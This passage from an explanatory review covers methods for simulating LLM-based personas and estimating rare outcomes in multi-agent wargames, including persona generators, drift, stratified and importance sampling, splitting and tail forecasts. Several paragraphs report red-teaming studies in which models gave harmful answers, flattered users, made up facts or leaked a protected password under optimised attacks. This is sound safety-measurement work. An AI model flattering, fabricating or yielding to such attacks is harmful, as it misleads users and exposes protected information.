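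AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves code by trial and selection, revised the generator over 500 rounds, using the personas' scores for coverage and the five other diversity measures. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed changes to the prompts and the sampling rules, and AlphaEvolve kept the programs that scored best. It developed ten lines of programs separately and periodically replaced the weakest with copies from the strongest. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, but the finished generator takes little compute to run.

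The program with the best overall score writes a first-person paragraph about how the character interprets events. One of its personas for the 2035 questionnaire is an electrician who has lost his work to automation. In any new situation, he asks what people like him are losing and who profits. Another successful program writes rules of the form "if this happens, then I do that".

### Coverage results and their limits

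Paglieri and colleagues compared the evolved generator with four other sources of personas. Nemotron Personas, an NVIDIA dataset of 100,000 characters based on US demographic statistics, represents density matching. For "diversity prompting", Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the original generator to make its personas more varied. Concordia's default generator invents formative memories, starting in childhood. The fourth and simplest source supplies only a name.

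The table gives results for the ten test questionnaires, which the search did not use. The last column comes from the comparison with people's personality tests, which measured the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

| Source of personas | Coverage, 25 personas | Coverage, 100 personas | Hull volume, 25 personas | Hull volume, 100 personas | Coverage of human Big Five answers |
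|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 82% | 59% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 62.9% |
| Nemotron Personas | 73% | 31% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 51.5% |
| Diversity prompting | 65% | 52% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 54.1% |
| Default Concordia generator | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 44.0% |
| Name only | 44% | 23% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 28.1% |

On the Big Five, 98% of the evolved personas fell within the range of human answers, so very little of the extra variety came from impossible personalities. Their distribution was also the closest to the human one, with a KL divergence of 0.99, compared with 3.00 for Nemotron Personas. The other populations were so narrow that spreading the personas out also brought the share of each personality closer to the human share. This may not happen elsewhere, because the search rewarded an even spread and never used human shares.

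The evolved generator comes first in every column, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The fairest comparison is with diversity prompting, which also adapts its personas to the axes. On the 40 questionnaires used for training and validation, coverage was 72% for the evolved generator and 68% for diversity prompting, a much smaller gap than on the ten test questionnaires. Paglieri and colleagues did not repeat the experiment to get error bars. Nemotron Personas had a clear disadvantage because its characters are a random sample of an American population, while some test questionnaires concern Vikings, Camelot and Mongolian nomads.

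Paglieri and colleagues also state that the order of the methods stays the same with 100 personas, but in their figures Nemotron Personas falls from second place to fourth, both in coverage and in the average of all the measures. Its hull volume shrank from 0.24 to 0.08, although a larger random sample from the same dataset should on average have a larger hull, because the hull of all 100 personas contains any 25 of them. The average distance between personas, which should not depend on sample size, fell from 2.56 to 0.90. Something other than the number of personas probably changed between the two tests, so the comparison with Nemotron Personas is unreliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

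Some evolved personas also state their own scores on the axes that the questionnaire measures. The electrician's description, for example, puts his "AGI Threat Appraisal" at 0.91 and his "Opportunity Appraisal" at 0.23. High coverage therefore partly shows that Gemma can turn a stated score into matching answers. The Big Five test was not entirely new either, because Gemini used the Big Five questionnaire as one of four examples when it wrote the others. The search did not use the human answers, though.

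For a wargame, it matters more whether the personas act differently. Paglieri and colleagues tested this by having personas tell jokes and argue after a car crash. Characters from the other generators stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Among the evolved personas, one pair traded insults until a driver demanded the police, while another pair worried about each other's comfort and one of them offered a biscuit. The evolved generator also did better on average on measures based on text embeddings, though Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are noisy. They did not compare the scenes with how real drivers behave, and no game master decided the consequences of the characters' actions.

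The generator does work with other models. Test coverage was 81% when Qwen 3.5 27B replaced Gemma and 75% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A researcher could therefore use the same program with different models and choose axes such as willingness to reject talks. They would need a separate test with complete runs to find out whether the resulting leaders start more wars, and by what routes.

### Detail written by the model

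*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compares texts written with detailed personas, with brief ones and with none. Personas made the vocabulary more varied, particularly in larger models, but fine detail added very little compared with setting a length limit in the prompt. The paper's measures cover words and repetition, not events, so the gain from personas may be less useful in a simulation than it appears.

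Detail can also make a population less realistic. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about a million personas at four levels of detail. The simplest personas had only age, sex, race and state, drawn from US census data that preserve how these characteristics occur together. At the second level, a model chose attributes such as income and occupation from fixed categories. At the third, it added subjective attributes such as political views and hobbies, and at the fourth, it wrote a free-form description. The personas then voted in simulated presidential elections.

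With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and voter, the simplest personas came closest to the real 2024 election result. The more the model wrote, the further the vote moved left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. Results for 2016 and 2020 shifted the same way, though those elections were probably in the training data. A map of winners exaggerates the error, because a moderate shift in votes can flip many states at once. But Li and colleagues also measured the distance between simulated and real vote shares, and found the bias with other combinations of models. The chatbot version of Yi-34B was an exception and leaned right.

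A possible explanation is that the descriptions became more positive in tone as they became more detailed. Li and colleagues often found words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", but hardly any mention of hardship or social difficulties. A crisis simulation with such personas would have few leaders with old grudges or officers close to a breakdown.

The evolved personas of Paglieri and colleagues are also long and written by a model, so length alone cannot be the problem. Their generator fixes each character's position on the axes before adding detail, which prevents the model from making everyone moderate and agreeable. One instruction for revising the code also called for at least one memory of failure, trauma or regret. Neither study tested which of these differences matters.

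### Identity groups

A demographic label can make the simulated members of a group too alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people. Each prompt named one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman, a member of Generation Z or a person with impaired vision, and each model gave 100 free-text answers per question. On nearly every measure, the models' answers were less varied than those of people with the same identity. When the answers were sorted into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three.

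The answers within each group were so similar that even a population with exactly the right demographic shares could vary too little. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem, since GPT-4 became incoherent at 1.4 and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. The experiments date from 2023, and newer models may do better.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. This explanation is doubtful, because the usual training objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when a model reproduces rare answers at their true frequency. The losses of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured during fine-tuning better explain a chatbot's narrow answers, although nobody has tested this with identity prompts.

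The models also tended to describe some groups as outsiders see them. Wang and colleagues asked people to answer as themselves and to imitate members of other groups. On questions about what life is like for a group, the models' portrayals of people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not see the crowds at the border. Such a persona would produce a difference between groups, but one based on a stereotype. Replacing a group's label with a name typical of the group brought portrayals of Black men and women closer to their own answers in most cases.

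Demographic labels may be unnecessary if the aim is only to widen the range of answers. Wang and colleagues also compared labels for age, race, gender and disability with personas made of everyday facts, such as a favourite meal or the name of a cat. The everyday personas gave the widest coverage with three of the four models. With the fourth, personality types and star signs did well. GPT-4 repeated details of the persona in its answers, which inflated its score on one measure.

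### Personas that fade during a run

A persona can lose its influence as a conversation goes on. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and a vampire, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues consisted of questions about the character, and others of ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the model the same test questions after each cut.

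The models stayed in character less well as the dialogues grew longer, especially when they had tasks to complete. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from those expected of the character and towards those the same model gave without a persona. This happened even though the character's description remained in the prompt throughout and every dialogue fitted within the model's context window. Including the persona in every prompt, as Snow Globe does, is therefore not enough to prevent drift. A wargame resembles the dialogues with tasks, since a leader has to solve a problem while staying in character.

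Conversations between models can drift sooner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, an old model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also cites an experiment in which telling agents to debate made their personas less stable. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one suggested cause is that the model attends less to its original instructions as the rest of the text grows.

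Drift towards a common default makes runs that began differently more alike, and it can greatly reduce the probability of an outcome that takes several steps. Suppose that, in the earlier war example, the same leader has to make all three unusual choices, and that each has a probability of 0.3 with the persona and 0.1 without it. If the persona keeps its full effect, the probability of war is still 0.027. If it has lost half its effect by the second choice and all of it by the third, the probability is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006.

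A questionnaire may fail to detect this drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), seven models' reports about their own personas stayed stable during conversations, while strong and moderate traits became less visible in what the models wrote. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the models' questionnaire answers changed too. The two studies used different personas and conversations, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Either result is a problem for the coverage scores of Persona Generators, because its agents answer each question with a cleared memory, before any drift can occur.

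*SPASM* (2026) describes a way to measure drift without disturbing the conversation. Before each turn, a separate call gives the model the persona, the conversation so far and a fixed set of questions about the character. The researchers compare the answers with those from the start, without adding any of them to the conversation. In a wargame, a researcher might ask the premier whether Tyriana is worth a war. Because such answers can stay the same while behaviour changes, the researcher should also compare what hawks and doves do on early and late moves.

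Fine-tuning on relevant data may help a model maintain its personas. *Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, measured how accurately a classifier could tell which character was speaking. This accuracy changed between early and late turns by an average of 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the change in 12 of 18 comparisons. This evidence is modest, because a result at least that good would occur about one time in eight if fine-tuning had no effect and the comparisons were independent.

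### Populations based on human data

The persona collection *PersonaFactory* (2026) contains 743,010 characters from 177 countries, after a judge model and a filter for near-duplicates removed others. But these figures don't measure how differently the characters would behave. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the usual persona attributes explained less than 10% of the variation in how people labelled texts. A researcher who wants realistic differences in behaviour has to choose attributes that influence the decision in question.

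*HAG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a population's demographics to a topic. A language model selects the relevant characteristics and arranges them in a tree. It might first estimate the share of each age group among people who discuss the topic, then the share of each education level within each age group. Multiplying the shares along a branch gives that kind of person's share of the population. The program fills these shares with real respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and a model invents people only where respondents are too few.

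This reduced errors in the population's make-up by an average of 37.7% across the comparisons. For film reviewers, though, personas written directly by a model had a lower average KL divergence from the reference population (1.04 versus 1.33). The reference data are also weak, because a language model inferred the demographics from people's posts and reviews. Chen and colleagues found 92% agreement in a manual check, but that does not establish the writers' actual demographics.

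HAG multiplies each group's share by the size of the population and rounds the result, which is a drawback for rare outcomes because small groups can round to zero. In a population of 100, for example, a group with a share of 0.4% would get 0.4 places, and so none after rounding. A random draw of 100 people would include at least one member of that group 33% of the time, whereas HAG leaves the group out every time unless a later adjustment of the total restores it.

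MetaPersona adds psychological traits that earlier research has linked to the outcome. Ye and colleagues used a language model to extract variables and relationships from the abstracts of 11,638 studies of people. For a question about belief in false news, MetaPersona finds relevant studies and selects a few traits, such as the tendency to think analytically. It then draws demographics from real survey or census records and assigns each persona trait values that depend on its demographics.

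Ye and colleagues tested the method with three models against three simpler ways of creating personas. It performed strongly on belief in misinformation and attitudes to AI tools, but results were mixed on attitudes to income redistribution. The work is still in progress. Less of the population comes from measured data than one might expect from the number of studies. Abstracts rarely report full distributions, and most give only the direction of an effect, so a language model supplied the shape of each trait's distribution and many of the effect strengths.

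MetaPersona uses a Gaussian copula to combine the traits, a formula that links them as if they came from a joint bell curve. This makes people with two extreme traits very rare. With a correlation of 0.5, someone in the top 5% for one trait has a 24% chance of being in the top 5% for the other. For the top 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. If extreme recklessness and extreme distrust occur together more often than this in reality, the simulated population will have too few people with both.

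Basing personas on detailed information about real people does not guarantee realistic variety. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reviews earlier work on "digital twins", personas based on the survey answers of particular people. The twins reached 87.7% of the maximum accuracy possible given how consistently people answer, but their answers varied markedly less than those of the real people. In a follow-up on new material, the correlation between twins and people was only about 0.20, and the twins' answers moved towards the population average. Dahiya works for a company that sells audience simulations, but these results come from other researchers.

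The choice of method depends on the simulation's purpose. HAG suits questions about an ordinary public whose make-up changes with the topic, such as how an online argument about Tyriana might develop. MetaPersona is more useful when research has identified the traits that matter, such as when estimating how many people would believe a false report of a border clash. Persona Generators is better for finding unusual courses of events, because it deliberately creates people whom a representative sample would rarely include. For the two leaders, no survey shows how common each kind of president or premier is. A researcher can generate a wide range of leaders but needs another basis for weighting each one in the estimate.

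## Turning widened runs into estimates of rare outcomes

Giving unusual characters extra runs makes rare outcomes easier to observe. But the share of runs that end in an outcome then no longer estimates its probability, because the share also depends on how many runs the researcher gave each character.

The distortion can be large. In the earlier population, 10% of people are reckless, and the disaster requires three reckless steps by the same person. Its probability is 0.512 for a reckless person and 0.000125 for anyone else. If each group gets half of the runs, about 25.6% of runs end in disaster, although the true probability is 5.1%.

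### Weighting groups of runs

To correct this, the researcher estimates the probability within each group and combines the results according to the groups' real shares:

estimate = Σ wᵢ kᵢ/nᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of group i in the target population, nᵢ is the number of runs the group received, and kᵢ is the number of those runs that had the outcome. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give the correct 0.051. Statisticians call the method stratified sampling.

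With the right weights, the extra runs for reckless people make the estimate more precise. The standard error is 0.0023 with 500 runs per group, compared with 0.0070 for 1,000 people drawn at random from the population. Random sampling would take about 9,400 runs to match that precision.

The shares are a larger source of error. Nearly all of the 0.051 comes from the reckless group, so doubling that group's share nearly doubles the estimate. If the researcher knows only that between 5% and 20% of people are reckless, the probability lies between about 0.026 and 0.10. With the share fixed at 10%, the 95% interval for sampling error is only 0.047 to 0.056. More runs would narrow that interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about the share.

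For members of the public, censuses and surveys can supply the shares. A company that simulates its customers can count how many past conversations involved angry or confused people. For presidents and generals, a researcher can examine historical cases, but there are few of them. If four out of 40 comparable leaders had behaved recklessly, the exact 95% interval for the share would be 3% to 24%, and the probability of disaster could be from 0.014 to 0.12. Experts can also estimate the shares. A language model's guess is a poor substitute because it may reflect the same biases as the simulated leaders.

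A single figure is defensible if the shares come from good data on the target population, or if the groups' probabilities are so similar that the shares hardly matter. Otherwise, the researcher should give a range. With no information about the shares, the range runs from the lowest group probability to the highest. For the pairs of leaders in Hogan and Brennen's wargame, that would be 5% to 70%, so the separate results for doves, hawks and mixed pairs are more informative than any combined figure.

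Engineers use ranges similarly when they are unsure of the probabilities in a formal model. As *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* explains, the model checker PRISM accepts an interval, such as 0.85 to 0.95, in place of a single probability, and can calculate the best and worst cases that the intervals allow. PRISM cannot analyse a free-text wargame, but the calculation is easy to do by hand for a short chain of events. If each of the three unusual choices that lead to war has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the probability of war is between 0.001 and 0.027.

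### Importance sampling

A researcher can weight each run instead of whole groups. The researcher can then make the simulated agents more dangerous and use the weights to correct for the change.

Let G be the distribution of trajectories in the more dangerous simulation, and let 1(τ) equal 1 if trajectory τ has the property φ and 0 if it does not. The original simulator's probability of φ is

Q(φ) = Σ Q(τ) 1(τ),

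summed over all trajectories. Multiplying and dividing each term by G(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

Q(φ) = Σ G(τ) × [ Q(τ)/G(τ) ] × 1(τ).

The right-hand side is the average value of [Q(τ)/G(τ)] 1(τ) over runs drawn from G. The researcher can therefore do n runs of the more dangerous simulation and calculate

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(τᵢ) 1(τᵢ), with w(τ) = Q(τ)/G(τ).

The weight w is less than 1 for a trajectory that the new simulation produces too often and more than 1 for one that it produces too rarely. In the two-group population, a reckless person has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and anyone else has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Of the trajectories that have the property, G must be able to produce every one that Q can, because the estimate omits any that G cannot produce.

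In the war example, the simulator gives each of three unusual choices a probability of 0.1, so war has a probability of 0.001. A version that raises each probability to 0.5 produces a war in one run out of eight. Each run that ends in war gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008, and 0.125 × 0.008 recovers the original probability of 0.001. With 1,000 runs, the relative standard error is about 8%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 143,000 runs to match that.

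That gain depends on changing only the choices that affect the outcome. If the new version also changed 20 choices unrelated to war, again raising one option's probability in each from 0.1 to 0.5, the weights would vary so much that importance sampling would need about 160 times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. This is a serious problem for language models, because a run consists of thousands of tokens and a change to the model can affect the probability of each one.

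The estimate can also be too low without any sign of the error in the results. For example, a false radar alarm might be a second route to war, also with a probability of 0.001, which the more dangerous version happens to reduce to 0.00001. In that case, 1,000 runs have a 99% chance of containing no war by this route. The estimate will then be about 0.001 instead of 0.002, with a small standard error.

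Misread runs can instead make the estimate too high. A run in which all three people make the usual choice has a weight of (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8. If the reader wrongly finds a war in one such run in a sample of 1,000 runs, the estimate rises by 0.0058, almost six times the true value. Researchers should therefore hand-check the positive runs with the largest weights.

### A test on language models

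Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that was more likely to give harmful ones, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

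A single answer to a request is weak evidence about the risk that a model will answer it harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

For most requests, 1,000 weighted answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, using 5% of the samples that plain Monte Carlo needed. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

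The evidence is weaker for still rarer answers. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only once on average in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so those samples provide only a rough check. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests from the comparison when the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are far below one in a million, and nothing in the study independently confirms them.

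Rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases. Even a precise estimate for one wording of a crisis may therefore be a poor guide to the same crisis worded differently.

Angell and colleagues tested only single answers, but they give a formula for conversations. The weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of the model's turns. The simulated user's turns cancel because they have the same probabilities in both versions. In a wargame, the product would include every agent's turns, and the game master's if the researcher changed it too. Nobody has shown that the weights remain manageable in such long runs. Researchers also can't use the method on many commercial models, because it requires the probability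 of each sampled token under both versions, and Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's parameters to create the altered one.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting makes rare outcomes more common without changing the model. The researcher divides the path to the outcome into stages, copies the runs that reach each stage and continues the copies from there. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with neutrons entering a protective shield. Few get through, but a neutron that has reached one depth has a reasonable chance of getting a little deeper.

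In the Tyrianan crisis, the stages might be the collapse of talks, a troop movement across the border, an exchange of fire and full-scale war. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start 1,000 runs and continue each until talks collapse or the game ends.
2. Save the complete state of every run in which talks collapse, at the moment when this happens.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from saved states picked at random, and continue them until troops cross the border or the game ends.
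4. Repeat this for the remaining stages, then multiply the shares of runs that succeeded at each stage.

If γᵢ is the probability of reaching stage i from the stage before it, the result is

Q(φ) = γ₁ × γ₂ × γ₃ × γ₄.

With a probability of 0.1 at each stage, about 100 of the 1,000 runs succeed each time, and the estimated probability of war is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. According to the error formula that Jegourel and colleagues use, the relative standard error is at least

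√( Σ (1 − γᵢ)/γᵢ / n ) = √( 36/1,000 ) ≈ 19%,

where n is the number of runs per stage. In the best case, the 95% interval is about 0.00007 to 0.00016. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 278,000 complete runs for the same precision. With only 4,000, it would have a 67% chance of producing no war at all.

The choice of stages affects the precision of the estimate. If the first three had a probability of 0.5 each and the last had 0.0008, the product would still be 0.0001, but the relative standard error would be at least 112%. Jegourel and colleagues describe an adaptive version that avoids this by setting the stages during the simulation. It scores each run by how close it has come to the outcome and keeps a fixed proportion of the runs, choosing those with the highest scores. A good score reflects the chance that the run will still reach the outcome, so the number of troops at the border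 would be a poor score if most wars began with a false alarm.

Splitting needs saved states but no token probabilities, so it works with commercial models. A saved state in a wargame must include the written record, each agent's memory, any tracked quantities and the number of moves played. Saved states take up little space, and the researcher can reload them as often as needed.

However, output homogeneity can cancel this benefit. The method depends on copies of a run diverging after they are copied. If a model always continues a given record the same way, all copies succeed or fail together. The original 1,000 runs would then include about 100 that pass the first stage, ten that pass the second and one that passes the third, just as in plain Monte Carlo, and the other 3,000 runs would add no information. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so researchers should report how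 many of the original runs the final ones descend from. If 100 simulated wars all descend from the same three runs, they provide much less evidence than the formula implies.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* reports tests of both approaches on conventional models. Importance sampling did better on fault trees, which show how component failures combine to bring down a system. The splitting tools FIG and MODES used plain Monte Carlo on these models because the main failures took too few steps to divide into useful stages. Splitting was generally more reliable on queues that gradually fill up. In one case, the importance-sampling tool ran for 30 minutes and estimated an overflow probability of (1.3 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁸, when the correct value was 9 × 10⁻⁸. Splitting therefore seems better suited to crises that escalate step by step, and importance sampling to sudden disasters.

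### Staged searches over prompts

Multiplying probabilities across stages also works when the input is what is rare. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often a randomly generated prompt causes an extremely long or repetitive answer. Its method, RareTrap, requires only prompts and the model's responses.

RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most extreme responses. It then generates 900 variations of these, accepting only changes that keep the response at least as extreme as the threshold set by those 100, and repeats the selection. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a medium reasoning setting, the thresholds were 492, 1,022, 2,243 and finally 6,000 tokens. Each of the first three stages kept a tenth of the prompts, and about 23% of the last set reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate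 was 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 0.00023. This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of plain samples would have produced fewer than one such response on average.

In four tests on more common events, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain Monte Carlo. Eshra and colleagues do not claim the same accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

These probabilities apply to prompts that a mathematical rule assembles from tokens, using another model's internal word representations. Changing that other model moved the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, had a 54.5% probability of giving an overlong response with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figures as rates in actual use. The same warning applies to a wargame in which a program generates the personas and opening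 situations.

A researcher could use RareTrap on a wargame by varying the personas and scoring each run for the intensity of fighting. A yes-or-no outcome would not be enough, because the method depends on identifying the peaceful runs that came closest to war. The agent-based simulation measured earlier took 446 seconds per run. At that speed, 3,700 runs would take 19 days.

### Extreme value forecasts

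Sometimes the riskiest situation is too rare to appear in the test. A researcher may have tested 1,000 versions of a crisis and want to know how dangerous the worst of 100,000 would be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, is one way to extrapolate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate the probability p that each test prompt triggers the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

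ψ = −ln( −ln p ),

which increases with p. For the highest scores, the theory suggests an approximately straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. To forecast the level that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n and solve for ψ.

If one prompt in 100 has a probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01, then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the trend is a straight line on log-log axes, −ln p falls by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 0.046, and one in 100,000 has a probability above 0.13.

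Jones and colleagues tested whether four Claude models, now long out of date, would reveal dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than one order of magnitude must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Such forecasts can be used to warn that a danger may grow with scale, but they are too uncertain to use as probabilities.

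Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. They mostly used the probability of one specific output, which a model can calculate in a single pass. A researcher can't calculate p this way for a wargame and would need many runs to estimate it for each version of the crisis. Angell and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to obtain p that takes less computation.

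Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models. One reason such forecasts fail is that the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, and a line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts gives no information about such attacks. A set of 891 usually contained at least one.

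They address this by training the model until its risks follow the line. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set and penalised errors in the forecast. They also added a restriction to discourage improvements in the forecast that came from making the model more dangerous. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 14 in a simple navigation game. They used models with at most 8 billion parameters and tested them mostly on new cases of the same kinds as in training.

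This could help the developer of an AI agent, who can train the agent before releasing it. It does not help when agents stand for people, because the training would make the simulated president's failures more predictable without changing the real president. Schwarzer and Niekum also acknowledge that no forecaster can predict rare inputs from common ones if the common ones carry little information about the rare ones.

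### Errors that better sampling cannot correct

Importance sampling and splitting estimate Q(φ) more efficiently than plain Monte Carlo but, like extra runs, they don't change the difference between Q(φ) and P(φ). The table uses the earlier example of a war that requires three unusual choices, each with a real probability of 0.3. It shows the expected estimate and its standard error for 1,000 runs in total, under two versions of the simulator. One version gives each choice a probability of 0.1, and the other uses sampling settings that exclude the officer's decision to open fire.

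| Method | Each choice has a probability of 0.1 | Opening fire is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0 |
| Importance splitting, three stages | 0.001 ± 0.0003 | 0 |
| Importance sampling | 0.001 ± 0.00008 | 0 |
| Real probability | 0.027 | 0.027 |

If opening fire is impossible in the simulator, splitting never gets past the second stage. An altered simulator used for importance sampling might allow the officer to fire, but every resulting war would have a weight of zero. Extreme value forecasts and staged searches over prompts have the same limit because they also start from the simulator's own behaviour.

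Data from outside the simulation can correct part of the error. If human players reject talks in 15 out of 50 games, the researcher can replace the simulated leader's probability of 0.1 with 0.3, which triples the weight of every simulated war. The estimate rises to 0.003, or 0.0018 to 0.0045 given the uncertainty in the human result. It is still nine times too low because the simulated commander and officer remain too cautious, and correcting each of them requires data on how people make that decision.

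### Forced events and adversarial runs

If the simulation never produces an event by itself, a researcher can insert it. For example, the second move of the Taiwan Strait wargame began with a weapon that had misfired. Reid and colleagues recommend such interventions, along with adversarial testing, as a better way to explore tail risks than many runs under normal conditions. They suggest cutting communications, making software tools fail, withholding important information or adding a malfunctioning agent.

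Forcing an event in a simulation shows what could follow it, but not how often the whole sequence would occur. If 40 out of 100 runs end in war after a forced border shooting, the simulated probability of war given that shooting is about 40%. The probability of the shooting itself has to be estimated from another source. If it were 1%, wars following such a shooting would add about 0.4 percentage points to the overall probability of war.

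Even this multiplication can be wrong, because a forced event may happen to the wrong person. In the two-group population, the probability that someone takes a first reckless step is 0.125. Forcing that step on a randomly chosen person leads to two more reckless steps with a probability of

0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 0.066.

Among people who take the first step on their own, the probability is 0.41, because most of them are reckless. Multiplying 0.125 by 0.066 gives a disaster probability of about 0.008, roughly a sixth of the true 0.051. Importance splitting avoids this error because it copies runs in which the step occurred naturally, including the character who took it.

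Adversarial runs search for conditions that produce a disaster. One success proves that the simulated system can fail in that way, which may be reason enough to repair it, even though the failure may never happen in practice. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised search can find behaviours too rare to occur in practice and can miss real dangers by looking in the wrong place. The share of successful attacks therefore depends on the attacker's skill and effort, so researchers should keep these runs out of any probability estimate. Reid and colleagues add that testers should work independently of the development team or have incentives to find real problems, because developers are under pressure to meet deadlines.

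### Reporting a simulated probability

Reid and colleagues describe risk assessment for systems of several agents as a new field without mature standards. Readers can still judge a simulated probability if the report contains the following information:

- the exact property, who or what decided whether each run had it, and how often that judgement was wrong in a sample checked by people
- the models and their versions, sampling settings, personas and wordings, with separate results for each important variation
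- the number of runs and the number with the outcome in each group, before any weighting
- the weights and their source, or a range if the source does not justify a single value
- for importance sampling, the largest weights, and for splitting, the number of original runs from which the final ones descend
- any comparison with real cases or human players
- the results of forced and adversarial runs, listed separately

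Reid and colleagues advise rechecking a judge model whenever the task, the agents' models or their connections change. The report should also state that a confidence interval covers only sampling error.

A suitable summary for the two-group population might read: "The disaster occurred in 256 of 500 runs with reckless characters and in none of 500 runs with other characters. If 10% of the population is reckless, the simulated probability of the disaster is about 5%. If the reckless share is between 5% and 20%, the probability is between about 2.6% and 10%. These figures assume that real people in each group behave like the simulated ones, which we have not tested."
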